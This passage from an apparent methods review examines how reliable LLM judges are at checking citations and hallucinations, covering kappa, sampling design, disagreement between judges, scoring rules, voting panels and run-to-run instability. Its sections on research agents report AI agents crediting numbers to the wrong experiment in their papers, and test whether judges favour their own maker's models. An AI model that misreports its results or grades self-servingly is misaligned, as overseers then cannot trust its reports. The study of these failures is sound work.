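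Even respectable validation studies can have wide confidence intervals. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two people check 100 of a judge's verdicts on whether a cited document supports a sentence, 50 for each of two models. The judge's average kappa with the two people was 0.71 for one model and 0.64 for the other. If about 19% of the 50 citations from the second model were faulty, the rate the judge found in the full data, the interval for 0.64 runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.92. The data can't show that the judge was better on one model than on the other.

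### Which items people label

Dassen and colleagues chose their verdicts at random, which is the easiest design to interpret because agreement in a random sample differs from agreement in the full data only by sampling error. The drawback is the amount of labelling required when faults are rare. If 2% of citations are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain about two faults, too few to estimate a judge's sensitivity. Finding 100 faults would mean labelling about 5,000 citations.

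Stratified samples reduce the amount of labelling needed by taking set numbers of items from different groups. Rao and Callison-Burch sampled by field and by the judge's label, with at least two items from every combination that occurred. When the groups depend on the judge's verdicts, researchers have to weight the results to match the groups' real proportions. Suppose a judge has flagged 1,160 of 10,000 citations, and people label 100 flagged and 100 passed ones. They find 16 faults among the flagged citations and none among the passed ones, so the judge appears to have caught every fault. If they had found one fault among the passed citations, it would have represented about 88 in the full set, and estimated sensitivity would have dropped from 100% to about 68%. Weighting removes the bias, but the sensitivity estimate still depends on very few items, so it makes sense to label many more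 passed citations than flagged ones.

Researchers can also increase the share of faulty items in a sample, by inserting errors or selecting items that look suspicious, to get a much more precise estimate of sensitivity. The estimate applies to ordinary use only if the added faults are about as hard to spot as natural ones. The sound items must also be realistic. In *CiteAudit*, GPT-5.2's specificity roughly halved when the sound references came from real manuscripts.

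Kappa from an enriched sample doesn't carry over to a collection with a different share of faulty citations. The judge from the 150-citation example has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its kappa is 0.80 if half the citations are faulty, 0.72 if a fifth are, and 0.24 if 2% are. In a validation study with equal numbers of sound and faulty citations, this judge's agreement with people would be at the top of the "substantial" range, even though most of its flags would be false alarms in a collection where 2% of citations are faulty.

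### Equal accuracy, different errors

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 data sets in which people have marked whether a document supports a claim. They split one data set into its parts, for a total of 14. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard ranks judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The two best judges were Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for this task, at 77.4%, and GPT-4-turbo, at 76.2%.

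Despite these similar scores, the two judges often flagged different claims. Their flag agreement was below 50% on 5 of the 14 data sets and below 65% on 9, and it was lower where unsupported claims were a minority. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong could reach different conclusions depending on the judge.

GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke also made different kinds of errors. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to specialist questions, GPT-4-turbo had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 68%, while Bespoke's figures were nearly the reverse. Both have a balanced accuracy of about 60%, but they would give different estimates of how many claims are unsupported. If the true rate were 20%, a judge with GPT-4-turbo's sensitivity and specificity would flag about 36% of claims, and a judge with those two figures swapped would flag about 51%.

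Godbole and Jia found that all five judges they tested on summaries of media interviews had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, yet some underestimated every system's error rate and others overestimated it. GPT-4-turbo underestimated the error rate by up to 12.9 percentage points per claim and up to 29.8 points per summary. The gap is larger per summary because a summary counts as faulty if any of its claims is, so missed errors accumulate.

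The judges missed about half of the unsupported claims that copied the most wording from the source, such as the quotation that loses its "not", at least in summaries and long answers. They also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily, which could penalize a model for writing in its own words. When the human labels showed a significant difference between two systems, the judges never reversed the ranking. However, they missed some real differences and found some significant ones that the human labels didn't support. Both GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke are old, so their error rates matter less than the finding that balanced accuracy didn't predict those rates.

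### Hard cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected summaries that are difficult to judge. They ran five hallucination detectors on summaries by ten models and kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed noisy passages, 660 summaries remained. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled these by hand. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and most were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

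The way the summaries were selected explains much of this. If two detectors disagree on every item in a sample, exactly one of them is right each time, so their accuracies must average 50%. Bao and colleagues used five detectors and didn't require disagreement on every summary, but selecting for disagreement still pulls accuracy towards 50%. Detectors that weren't used in the selection, such as GPT-4-Turbo, also scored below 60%, so the summaries do seem to be hard. The benchmark is useful for comparing judges on difficult cases but, as Bao and colleagues caution, it shows little about how often they err on ordinary ones.

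A judge can do much better on these summaries when it is given examples annotated by people. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, built FaithJudge, which shows a model nine other summaries of the same article along with the errors people marked in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached 84% balanced accuracy on a later, larger version of FaithBench, compared with at most 69% for methods without such examples. FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors (81% sensitivity) and passed 176 of 203 clean ones (87% specificity). These counts give a kappa of 0.64.

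These figures leave out 151 summaries, a fifth of the total, that the annotators placed in two intermediate categories. "Benign" summaries add something true that the article doesn't contain, and "questionable" ones are those people disagree about. FaithJudge flagged 40% of the benign summaries and 57% of the questionable ones. Its 84% therefore applies to clear-cut cases within a set of difficult articles. The method also requires people to annotate summaries of every article it covers, so it suits a leaderboard with fixed articles but not checks on whatever a chatbot cites.

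### Citation judges for deep research

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of citation judges. The researchers inserted errors into about 60% of the claims in a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes. Eight judges then graded 624 pairs of claim and citation on whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. One altered claim was that the Taylor series is a finite sum, but the textbook chapter it cited defines the series as an infinite sum, so the source is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

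The main measure is F1 for the "pass" class, which depends heavily on how common passes are. GPT-5-mini's F1 was 0.91 on relevance but 0.71 on support because 79% of sources were relevant and only 18% of claims had support. Its kappa was about the same on both, at 0.64 and 0.65. A judge that passed every source would get an F1 of 0.88 on relevance, higher than six of the eight judges scored.

The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the human-reviewed labels counted as supported. Wrongly rejecting supported claims matters more in ordinary use, where most citations are sound. If 10 of 100 citations were faulty, a judge with the lowest rate, 18%, would still flag about 16 of the 90 sound ones.

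Leung and colleagues also conclude that no judge is distinguishable from the others on factual support, because all the F1 intervals overlap. Overlap is not a reliable test here, because every judge graded the same pairs and a bootstrap of the difference between two judges could be more precise than comparing their separate intervals. Claude Opus 4.6, with an F1 of 0.75, may well be better than GPT-OSS-120B, with 0.65.

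The reference labels are a more serious problem. Six models graded every pair, and one person then reviewed their decisions, settling the 378 on which they disagreed. The reviewer may have been reluctant to overrule six models that agreed, so errors shared by all six could remain in the labels. Two of the six were also among the eight judges under test. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, but only 18% of the pairs were labelled as supported, so roughly half of the unaltered claims must not have been labelled as supported. Either the original report was badly sourced or the labels are too strict. If the labels are too strict, some of the judges' correct decisions may have been counted as errors.

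### When people miss the errors

People overlook errors too, especially in long answers that are mostly correct. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers check chatbot answers to medical questions section by section. In comparisons between two annotators on the same section, both saw no error 82% of the time, both saw one 2% of the time, and they disagreed 16% of the time. Flag agreement was only 13%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15.

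Cecil and Freedman then used GPT-5 as a judge to look for errors the annotators had missed. They sent 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed, to adjudicators with medical or fact-checking experience. By the adjudicators' standard, an individual annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors.

The share of the judge's flags that counted as correct depended heavily on which human labels served as the reference. It was 90% against the adjudicated labels but only 2% against the unanimous labels, in which all the annotators agreed on an error in just six sections.

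The true figure is probably between these two, though closer to the second. The adjudicators read the judge's comments before making their final decision, and a persuasive comment could have swayed them. They also sometimes counted missing information and bad citations as errors, which the original annotators had not been told to look for. The judge scored lower on new runs, whose flags the adjudicators had not seen. Among the adjudicators, two medical experts disagreed on 19% of the sections they both reviewed, and two fact-checkers disagreed on 33%.

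When human labelers miss errors, a judge that catches those errors agrees less with the labels than one that misses them too. Suppose 30 of 150 citations are faulty, and the labelers catch 24 of them without any false alarms. A perfect judge would flag all 30, but the comparison would count six of those flags as false alarms and give a kappa of 0.86. A worse judge that flagged only the 24 citations the labelers caught would get a kappa of 1.

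Agreement between people gives some idea of this limit. The two assessors in Dassen and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.71, so the judge's average of 0.68 was about as good as one could expect. In FaithBench, alpha was 0.75 for the choice between clean summaries and clear errors, but it was as low as zero in places in the first round, before the annotators had discussed their disagreements. The higher figure shows that specialists can reach a shared verdict after discussion, but not that another group would reach the same one.

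Published studies often lack the details needed to assess their human labels. Of the 64 evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, only 22 described any quality control, such as training or a pilot round, and six gave annotators examples. Eight reported all ten details the survey checked for, including the number of annotators, their expertise and their instructions. Of the 37 that reported agreement, 20 described it as high, 15 as medium and two as low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers with poor agreement left it out.

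## Studies that grade the same answers with different judges

Many studies have few human labels or none. Researchers can still find out how much a result depends on the judge by keeping the answers fixed and grading them again with another judge or a different scoring rule. The tested models have done nothing new in between, so any change in the rate comes from the grading. (Some of it may be chance, since a judge can change its verdict when it grades the same answer twice.)

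Changing the judge may change the measured rates, the ranking of the tested systems, or the size of the difference between them. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges graded 400 answers from an AI dental hygiene coach, half written by Qwen3-8B and half by Granite-4.1-8B. The share flagged as hallucinated ranged from 3.5% to 39%, depending on the judge and the model. All five judges flagged Qwen's answers more often, so the ranking held. But the gap was 17.5 percentage points with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge and between 1 and 3.5 points with the other four, whose intervals included zero. Without expert labels, nobody can tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol found errors that the others missed or wrongly flagged answers.

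### Five judges and one set of scientific answers

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used five judges to check the same citations. Four open models answered questions about the scientific literature, either on their own or within OpenScholar or PaperQA2, two systems that write cited answers from retrieved papers. The judges then decided whether each cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. They were AttrScore-3B (a small model trained to check attributions), OpenScholar's own checker, GPT-4o, the RAGAS tool, and DeBERTa, an entailment model like the one in ALCE.

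The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, but these extremes seem to come from different answers, since the 3% applies to models working on their own and the two research systems had somewhat higher rates. A fixed sample of 300 citations from the research systems gives a cleaner comparison. AttrScore flagged 4.3% of them as unsupported, GPT-4o 6.7% and DeBERTa 17.7%. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, with DeBERTa flagging about four times as many citations as AttrScore. The ranking was more stable, since under every judge the research systems' rates were a few points higher than those of the models working on their own.

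Goo and colleagues also tested the judges on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a collection of human-labelled scientific claims. They treat "supported" as the positive class, so the table lists their recall as specificity and their specificity as sensitivity.

| Judge | Sensitivity on SciFact | Specificity on SciFact | Kappa with human labels | Flagged among the 300 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
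| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 90% | 0.46 | 4.3% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% | 0.34 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 46% | 0.31 | 6.7% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 30% | 0.20 | not given |
| DeBERTa | 97% | 25% | 0.16 | 17.7% |

The judges differ more in strictness than in how well they distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. Three of them can give a score instead of a yes or no, and for these Goo and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. The results were 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.90 for DeBERTa and 0.87 for GPT-4o, which are too close to rank the three judges. Changing AttrScore's cut-off would make it about as strict as DeBERTa.

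Goo and colleagues argue that false alarms largely explain the higher rates, because the strict judges rejected so many supported claims in SciFact. This is plausible, but the SciFact error rates can't apply to the 300 citations. A judge with a specificity of 25% and a sensitivity of 97% would flag at least 75% of any collection, and DeBERTa flagged 17.7%. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o should have flagged at least 54% and AttrScore at least 10%. The research systems probably stay closer to the wording of their sources than SciFact's claims do, which would make support easier to recognize. The order of strictness was the same on both data sets, but the SciFact error rates can't be used to convert DeBERTa's 17.7% into a true rate.

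The judges also disagreed about which citations to flag. Counts derived from the percentages that Goo and colleagues published give a positive agreement of 0.27 to 0.30 and a flag agreement of 0.16 to 0.18.

| Judges | Flags by each | Flagged by both | Flag agreement | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
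| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The three values are nearly equal but have different causes. DeBERTa flagged nine of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, plus 44 others, so those two differ mainly in strictness. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations but had only five in common, so they differ on which citations are faulty. This comparison rests on few flags, though, and the 95% interval for the published value of 0.30 runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

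Results also depend on how much of the source a judge reads. Goo and colleagues gave their judges the whole cited passage, and warn that cutting it to a fixed opening portion makes the apparent unsupported rate several times higher.

### Ambiguous answers

Changing the scoring rule can change a rate as much as changing the judge. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* re-scores 3,950 answers that five models gave to questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The hallucination rate was 8.9% under one scoring rule and 31.3% under another. The 22.4-point difference is exactly the share of answers that the judge left as ambiguous, so it evidently comes entirely from how the rules treat those answers. These are factual errors, not attribution errors, but studies of attributions also need a rule for unclear verdicts.

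Three annotators checked 100 of the ambiguous answers and found that 77% were hallucinations the judge had failed to detect. Applying that share to all the ambiguous answers gives

8.9% + 0.77 × 22.4% = 26.1%

The preprint calls this the ground-truth rate, which is too strong a term because the estimate assumes that all of the judge's clear verdicts are correct. With only 100 labels, sampling error alone could also put the rate anywhere from about 24% to 28%. The estimate does show that counting ambiguous answers as sound would have been badly wrong here.

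In this study, the choice of judge and scoring rule affected the models' hallucination rates, their ranking and the gaps between them. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 7.2% to 27.8% across two judges and three scoring rules, and the ranking of the five models changed five times across those six combinations. The first judge rated 34% of Llama 70B's answers ambiguous but only 12.5% of Claude Sonnet's, so counting ambiguous answers as hallucinations instead of as sound moves the gap between the two models by 21.5 points.

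### Reported errors counted as hallucinations

Sometimes the scoring rule produces the entire measured effect. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws a claim from the preprint's first version. In the experiments, teams of three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. The agents exchanged no messages in one condition, and in another each agent received everything its teammates wrote. GPT-4o-mini compared the outputs with six facts about the trip and flagged every incompatible statement. In a later set of runs, the share of facts flagged rose from 28.9% without messages to 55.4% with them. Rodrigues had taken such an increase as a sign that the wrong destination was spreading from agent to agent.

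The original judge flagged even sentences in which an agent pointed out an error without adopting it, such as a planner writing that the booking agent has Lisbon but the task specifies Barcelona. Rodrigues therefore had three judges from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba regrade the saved outputs and record whether each wrong value was the agent's own assertion or a report of what another source said.

| Judge and rule | Effect of sharing outputs, in points | 95% interval |
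|---|---|---|
| Original judge, any incompatible statement | +26.5 | 22.5 to 30.5 |
| Three new judges, any incompatible statement | +20.0 | 15.2 to 24.7 |
| Same three judges, assertions only | −2.1 | −4.6 to +0.4 |

Replacing the judge removed 6.5 points of the effect, and changing the rule removed the remaining 20. The planner and the third agent, an advisor, wrote five of every eight graded outputs. The wrong destination affects two of the six facts, the city and the airport, so if these two agents had mentioned both errors in every output, the rate would have risen by 5/8 × 2/6 = 20.8 points. Their mentions of those errors added 20.4 points, but a majority of the judges never labelled any of the two agents' outputs as asserting the wrong city.

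People have not yet labelled any of these outputs, and the instructions invited the agents to point out conflicts. When Rodrigues removed those invitations in new trials, the increase in reported errors remained. In 32 trials with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agents, the two rules gave opposite results. With Opus 5.5 also as the judge, sharing outputs reduced wrong assertions from 15.6% of facts to 1.8% but raised the rate that includes reported errors from 34.5% to 57.3%. A judge of citations could make the same mistake, for example by flagging an answer that names an invented case only to warn the reader about it.

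### Numbers credited to the wrong experiment

When an agent runs experiments and writes a paper, it makes an attribution each time it reports a number as the result of an experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines such papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open scientific problems. The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed 21 of the 135 submissions for research integrity.

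Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand and found 53 that lacked support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but that number appeared in the files only as a running time in seconds. After weighting for how they sampled the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. This estimate comes from human labels, so changing the benchmark's judge would not affect it.

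The pass rate depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the official instructions and criteria. It passed 12, where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. This doubling is uncertain because the judges disagreed on only eight submissions, with Opus more lenient on seven of them. If the judges were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The share of failed criteria differed by 5.4 percentage points between the judges (p = 0.014), which is better evidence that they differ in strictness.

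| Maker of the agents | Criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Criteria failed, Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The ranking of the three groups stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic shrank from 13 points to 7, while Anthropic's lead over the open-weight group grew from 11 points to 16. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the difference between the judge models may not explain all of the change.

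### Blame for failed reproductions

A judge may have to explain an error as well as detect it. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 48 social science papers from the data and a description of the methods. They scored the results by comparing numbers, without a judge, but used GPT-5.4 to decide why a reproduction had gone wrong, such as a mistake by the agent or a necessary detail missing from the paper.

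Kohler and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6 assign the blame again for 334 of these divergences. GPT-5.4 had blamed the agent for 32.6% of them and Claude blamed it for 44.6%, a difference of 12 points (95% interval 5.6 to 19.7). Only two neighbors swapped places in the ranking of the seven agent systems, but the gap between Claude Code and GPT-5.3 Codex grew much larger. GPT-5.4 blamed Claude Code for 22.7% of its divergences and GPT-5.3 Codex for 23.2%. With Claude as the judge, Claude Code's rate was 20.6 points lower than Codex's.

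The human audit doesn't settle which judge is more accurate. Annotators confirmed GPT-5.4's explanation for 33 of 49 divergences, rejected 6 and were unsure about 10. When two people reviewed the same 27 divergences, they agreed on the explanation for only 13, mostly because one of them chose "unsure" more often. A precise percentage from either judge means little if people can't agree on what caused a divergence.

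### Testing for self-preference

That 20.6-point gap may mean that Claude, as a judge, favors answers from Claude models. A judge may also rate its own maker's models highly because they really are better, so researchers test for self-preference by comparing how two judges treat two groups of outputs. If GPT-5.4 were lenient towards GPT models, replacing it with Claude should increase the blame more for GPT models than for others.

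Kohler and colleagues found that the share of blame rose by 12.8 points for GPT models and 10.7 points for the rest. The difference of 2.1 points is in the expected direction, but its interval runs from −8.8 to 14.1. "The rest" also includes Claude Code, which Claude might judge more leniently. The two systems based on GLM-5, a model from a third developer, make a more neutral comparison group. Their combined share of blame rose by 17 points, more than the GPT models' share did, which does not support the idea that GPT-5.4 was judging GPT models leniently.

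Claude Code was the only system whose share fell, from 10 of 44 divergences to 9. This fits self-preference by Claude, but the best GPT system's share rose by only 4 points, so strong agents may have fewer doubtful cases for a stricter judge to reclassify. Divergences from nine papers are too few to distinguish these explanations.

In the integrity audit, the failure rate for Anthropic's agents was 8.6 percentage points lower when Opus 5.5 judged them than when GPT-6 Astra did. The difference was 2.2 points for OpenAI's agents and 3.8 for the open-weight group. Measured in points, this too looks like self-preference, but in relative terms the rate fell most for OpenAI's agents, by 63%, against 51% for Anthropic's agents and 13% for the open-weight group. OpenAI's agents failed only 3.5% of criteria under GPT-6 Astra, so their rate couldn't have fallen by 8.6 points. Alfaqeeh and colleagues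 found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Comparing two judges can at most show that they differ in how they treat two makers' models. Finding out which judge is biased requires human labels for outputs from both makers' models.

### What a panel of judges fixes

Researchers often respond to these problems by having several judges vote, which works well if the judges make independent errors. Take three such judges, each with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a collection where 20% of citations are faulty. One judge alone would flag 26% of the citations. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two judges are, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 97.2%, and it flags 21.7%. Even with equally good judges, the share flagged depends on the voting rule. It rises to 41.7% if one flag is enough and falls to 14.7% if all three judges must agree.

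In Rodrigues's new trials, whether sharing outputs between agents reduced or increased the error rate depended on how the labels from two Claude judges were combined. When an error counted only if both judges labelled it as asserted, sharing reduced the rate by 5.1 points. When one label was enough, sharing increased it by 1.6 points. Neither confidence interval included zero. The gap between these results means that the proportion of facts that exactly one judge labelled as asserted rose by 6.7 points when agents shared outputs, evidently because their discussions of conflicting information were harder to classify.

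Voting also can't remove errors that the judges share. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, which makes its nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), so no voting rule could correct those verdicts. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.206 for ten judges that compared pairs of answers, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors,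 so choosing judges from three companies doesn't guarantee three independent opinions.

Godbole and Jia found that judges with similar overall scores can still flag different answers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) reports detection scores of 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini on the same 2,700 answers. It concludes that the choice of judge made little difference, but supports this only with the overall scores.

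Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another language model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for a reported number in the agent's result files and compares the words around it with the labels in the file. On 129 hand-labelled numbers, the program accepted 57, of which 51 were sound, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 102, of which 91 were sound. Both accepted 52, of which 51 were sound. Requiring both to agree raised the share of correct acceptances from 89% to 98%, but left 43 of the 94 sound numbers for a person to check. The method of combining the two matters, since averaging a judge's score with a rule-based one brought no improvement in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*.

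Goo and colleagues object that a panel still has no reference, because a vote among judges with arbitrary cut-offs produces another arbitrary cut-off. Based on their published figures for 300 citations, a majority of AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o would flag between 5% and 8%. Requiring all three to agree would give less than 2%, and accepting any single flag would give 21% or 22%. This range is wider than the range across the three individual judges, which supports the objection. Voting does reduce independent errors, but the votes alone can't show which of these rates is closest to the truth. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues tested six sets of automated hallucination measures on 37 models and found that the measures often failed to match human judgments.

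Goo and colleagues propose using human labels to set the judge's cut-off. They placed it so that about 90% of 1,375 citations known to be unsupported scored below it. On average, this catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations, provided they resemble the labelled ones. However, the labelled ones were easy to catch, because each paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. The same cut-off caught only 37% of citations whose source discussed the right topic but contradicted the claim. Raising it to catch 90% of these harder cases would have flagged about 46% of the citations in the models' answers.

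## Studies that repeat the same test

Two judges may disagree about an answer partly because each judge's verdict can change when it grades the same answer again. A tested model can also cite different works when it receives the same prompt twice. Researchers measure this variation by repeating a test, but the result depends on which part they repeat.

If researchers ask the tested model for a new answer, they learn how much its citations vary. If they keep the answer and ask the judge for a new verdict, any change comes from the judge. If they repeat the test weeks later, the provider may have updated a model, or a web search may return different pages. Repeating the test on the same afternoon would miss such changes. The judge in Naboulsi's citation study, which relied on web searches, drifted during data collection.

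### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At zero, it always takes the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same output.

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The chips that run language models keep more digits, but the order of their additions can still change the result, and that order depends on which other requests they are processing at the time, as Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Reproducibility*.

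These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and every later token then follows from a different text. Fu and colleagues ran prompts through four small open models alongside varying numbers of other prompts. They found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. Borderline verdicts should therefore be the least stable.

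Users of a hosted model can't control what else the provider's machines are doing, and the provider may send identical requests to different hardware. In *MÖVE*, a German benchmark for public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) set GPT-4o mini to temperature zero and fixed its random seed, the number that starts the random draws. The model's scores still varied between runs.

### Four judges, ten runs each

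Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how often judges' verdicts change at temperature zero with each judge's version held constant. Four judges each graded the same stored answers from ten models ten times. On two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the judge decides whether a model's answer to a user's request is better than a baseline model's. These general judging tasks have no citations to check, so their flip rates may not apply to attributions.

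Ten runs make 45 pairs. If a judge prefers the model's answer in seven runs and the baseline's in three, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the flip rate for that item is 47%. The judge's flip rate is the average over all items.

| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
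| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in every run on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The other judges had similar rates of disagreement on their own unstable items, so the differences in the table come almost entirely from how many unstable items each judge had. Some of Haiku's apparent stability may be artificial, because Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from returning saved copies of earlier verdicts.

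Flips are probably more common with more randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports an average flip rate of about 14% for two judges at temperature 1, although it covers only 29 tasks.

The overall results were much more stable than the individual verdicts. No candidate went from beating the baseline overall to losing to it, and each judge put the same model first in every run, but lower positions were less stable. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed in at least 51% of the pairs of runs. Even Haiku's top five changed in at least 36%, because two models were almost tied for fifth place and a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them.

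Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models with an expected winner, such as a newer model over its predecessor. Twelve of these orderings held in all ten of Gemini's runs. Only one of the three failures came from instability, with Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B swapping places in four of the ten runs. In the other two, Gemini consistently favored the unexpected model.

Only eight orderings held in every run of every judge that graded them. Another four held in all of Gemini's runs but failed this stricter test, three because at least one other judge usually ranked the other model higher, and one because Sonnet 4.5 reversed it in a single run. Changing the judge therefore reversed more of these orderings than repeating the test did. The test is strict because every additional run is another chance for an ordering to fail. Ten orderings hold if each judge's majority result counts instead.

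### A stable total with changing verdicts

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) examined how a total score can stay nearly constant while individual verdicts change. For 500 Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4.1 judged stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini against those from o3-mini, in three identical runs on the same day at temperature zero. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but two runs disagreed about the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on an average of 21.2% of prompts.

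Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favor of o3-mini. Changes should roughly cancel like this whenever the judge and its instructions stay the same, because repeating the test gives neither model an advantage. If chance alone decided the direction of each change, the typical imbalance would be about 10 (√105), and the actual imbalance was 7.

A change of about one point can still alter a model's rank on a leaderboard where scores are close. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in the three runs.

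The flip rate is probably higher than in Ayyagari's experiment because the two models were evenly matched. The Arena-Hard baseline in Ayyagari's experiment was a 2023 version of GPT-4 that newer models often beat easily. Yorke's breakdown supports this explanation. Repeating the test changed 43% of the outcomes that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but only about 5% of those with the widest margins.

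Instructions also affected repeatability. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before giving its verdict, between 17.7% and 21.2% of outcomes changed on a second run, depending on the other instructions, compared with between 2.0% and 7.0% when it gave only a verdict. This fits the rounding explanation, since a shorter output has fewer points at which two runs can diverge. But the more repeatable judge wasn't necessarily better, since a judge that passed every citation would have a flip rate of zero. With Arena-Hard's usual criteria, asking for the verdict alone raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%.

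Yorke also ran the usual setup in May and again in August, without fixing the version of GPT-4.1. About 19% of outcomes changed between May and August, no more than between runs on the same day. The results therefore showed no sign of drift, though a provider could update another model at any time.

### Repeat runs on summaries and citations

Few studies have repeated tests of attributions, but some have repeated related tests. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three open models decide whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, which resembles checking for unsupported attributions. Each model graded the summaries three times with normal randomness. Agreement between a model's own runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B.

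Alpha gives an upper limit on the flip rate. With two labels, chance disagreement is at most about 50%, so an alpha of 0.79 means that two runs disagreed on at most 0.21 × 50%, or about 11%, of the summaries. The limits are 19% for DeepSeek and 34% for Llama. All three models were less consistent on MT-Bench, a general test in which they compared two conversations. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

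Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off the randomness makes judges less accurate, but the evidence for this is weak. Balanced accuracy on the summaries fell by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points for the three models, and no drop exceeded one standard deviation of that model's ordinary runs.

Dalerci and colleagues compared how much one judge's scores vary when it repeats a test with how much scores differ between judges. GPT-4o mini scored 200 outputs ten times each for faithfulness to their sources. The standard deviation of each output's ten scores averaged 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three different judges, the average was 0.100. Squaring the two figures suggests that the judges' own noise accounts for only about a fifth of the variance between judges.

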